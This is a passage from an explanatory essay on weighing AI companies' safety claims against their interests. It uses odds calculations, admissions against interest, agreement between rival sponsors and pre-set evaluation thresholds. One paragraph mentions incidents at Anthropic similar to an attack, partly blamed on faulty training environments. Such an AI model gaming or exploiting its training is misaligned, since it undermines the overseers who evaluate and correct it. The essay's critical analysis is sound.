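| "Low" | 56% | 14% | 4 | 80% |
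| "High" or "low", equally likely | 71% | 29% | 2.45 | 71% |

A report of low risk is worth the same 2.45 in the other direction. Because the two possible biases don't cancel out, the report is worth less than an honest study, but it would be worthless only if the sponsor reversed every unwelcome result.

The figure of 2.45 is closer to 1.95 than to 4 because the report is also evidence of what the sponsor wanted. A sponsor that wants "high" will produce more "high" reports, so seeing one raises the chance that this sponsor wanted "high" from 50% to 65%.

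Readers who have some idea of the sponsor's motive can judge a report better. Someone 80% sure that the sponsor wants "high" should multiply the odds by 2.1 after a "high" report and divide them by 3.1 after a "low" one. But all these figures are invented, and nobody has measured how often AI companies reverse results, so readers could easily discount a report by the wrong amount.

### Tests for an unclear interest

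A claim is more credible if making it hurts the speaker's interests. In his essay, Amodei admitted that incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less severe, had happened at Anthropic, and Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he partly blamed the company's poor filtering of faulty training environments. Admitting to poor safeguards embarrasses a company that sells itself on safety, so readers can give the admission close to full weight. His forecast about the internet hurts Anthropic much less, and readers should judge it on the reasons he gives.

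The same test applies to the companies' critics. Altman accused Anthropic, a competitor, of fear-based marketing, but he also said that some of the safety concerns were legitimate. The concession is more informative than the accusation because it helped his rival's case.

Agreement between studies is stronger evidence when their sponsors have opposed interests, as when rival makers test the same pair of drugs. In the example above, suppose two studies with different sponsors both report high risk. If the sponsors want the same answer but readers don't know which, the two reports together multiply the odds that risk is high by 4.9. If one sponsor wants "high" and the other wants "low", the reports multiply those odds by 7.8, even if readers can't tell which sponsor is which.

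*Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's call for a slower pace. But Ng accuses large AI companies of benefiting from fear as a group, so this isn't agreement between opposed interests. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic and a company that gives its models away agreed on a test of some danger, ran it separately and got the same result.

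Surveying researchers outside the companies is another check. Alexander cites Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over our future. This is good evidence that the worry isn't confined to executives with something to sell. However, Abdalla and Abdalla found that many academics also have company ties, and the survey answers are beliefs rather than test results.

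Readers can also check whether the company chose its method before seeing the result. Suppose a model scores 60 out of 100 on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. A company that sets the danger threshold afterwards can put it at 50 to make the model sound powerful, or at 70 to release the model without delay. Setting the threshold in advance prevents both, so this check works even when readers don't know which result the company prefers. It doesn't help if the company chose an unsuitable test.

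Commitments made in advance are also less useful if the company can rewrite them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth of its safety levels by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that when the company released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, it had published general thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning signs it had promised. Anthropic replied that it had changed the system in October 2024. That was months before the release, so the model's results may not have influenced the change, but outsiders can't rule out that they did, as they could if someone else had set the standard.

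### When motives matter

Guessing at motives can become a way to avoid the argument. Someone who dismisses every report of high risk as marketing and every report of low risk as a cover-up will never learn anything from a company's research. A self-interested claim can be true. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto notes that some people read Amodei's essay as a marketing ploy, but he takes it at face value because he can look for flaws without knowing why Amodei wrote it.

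It is right to ignore an author's motives when readers can check the argument for themselves. For example, Amodei compares a speed limit on AI's self-improvement to the treaties that limited nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that although satellites can count missiles, nobody outside a data centre can tell whether it is training a new model or answering questions about recipes. That objection is equally strong whether Amodei wants to reduce AI risk or raise Anthropic's share price.

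Motives matter more when readers have to take a company's word for something. Wang and Soni report that, according to Anthropic, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. The figure is too low to look like boasting, which makes it more believable. But outsiders would need access to the company's records to find out whether that week was typical and what the company counted as safety work.
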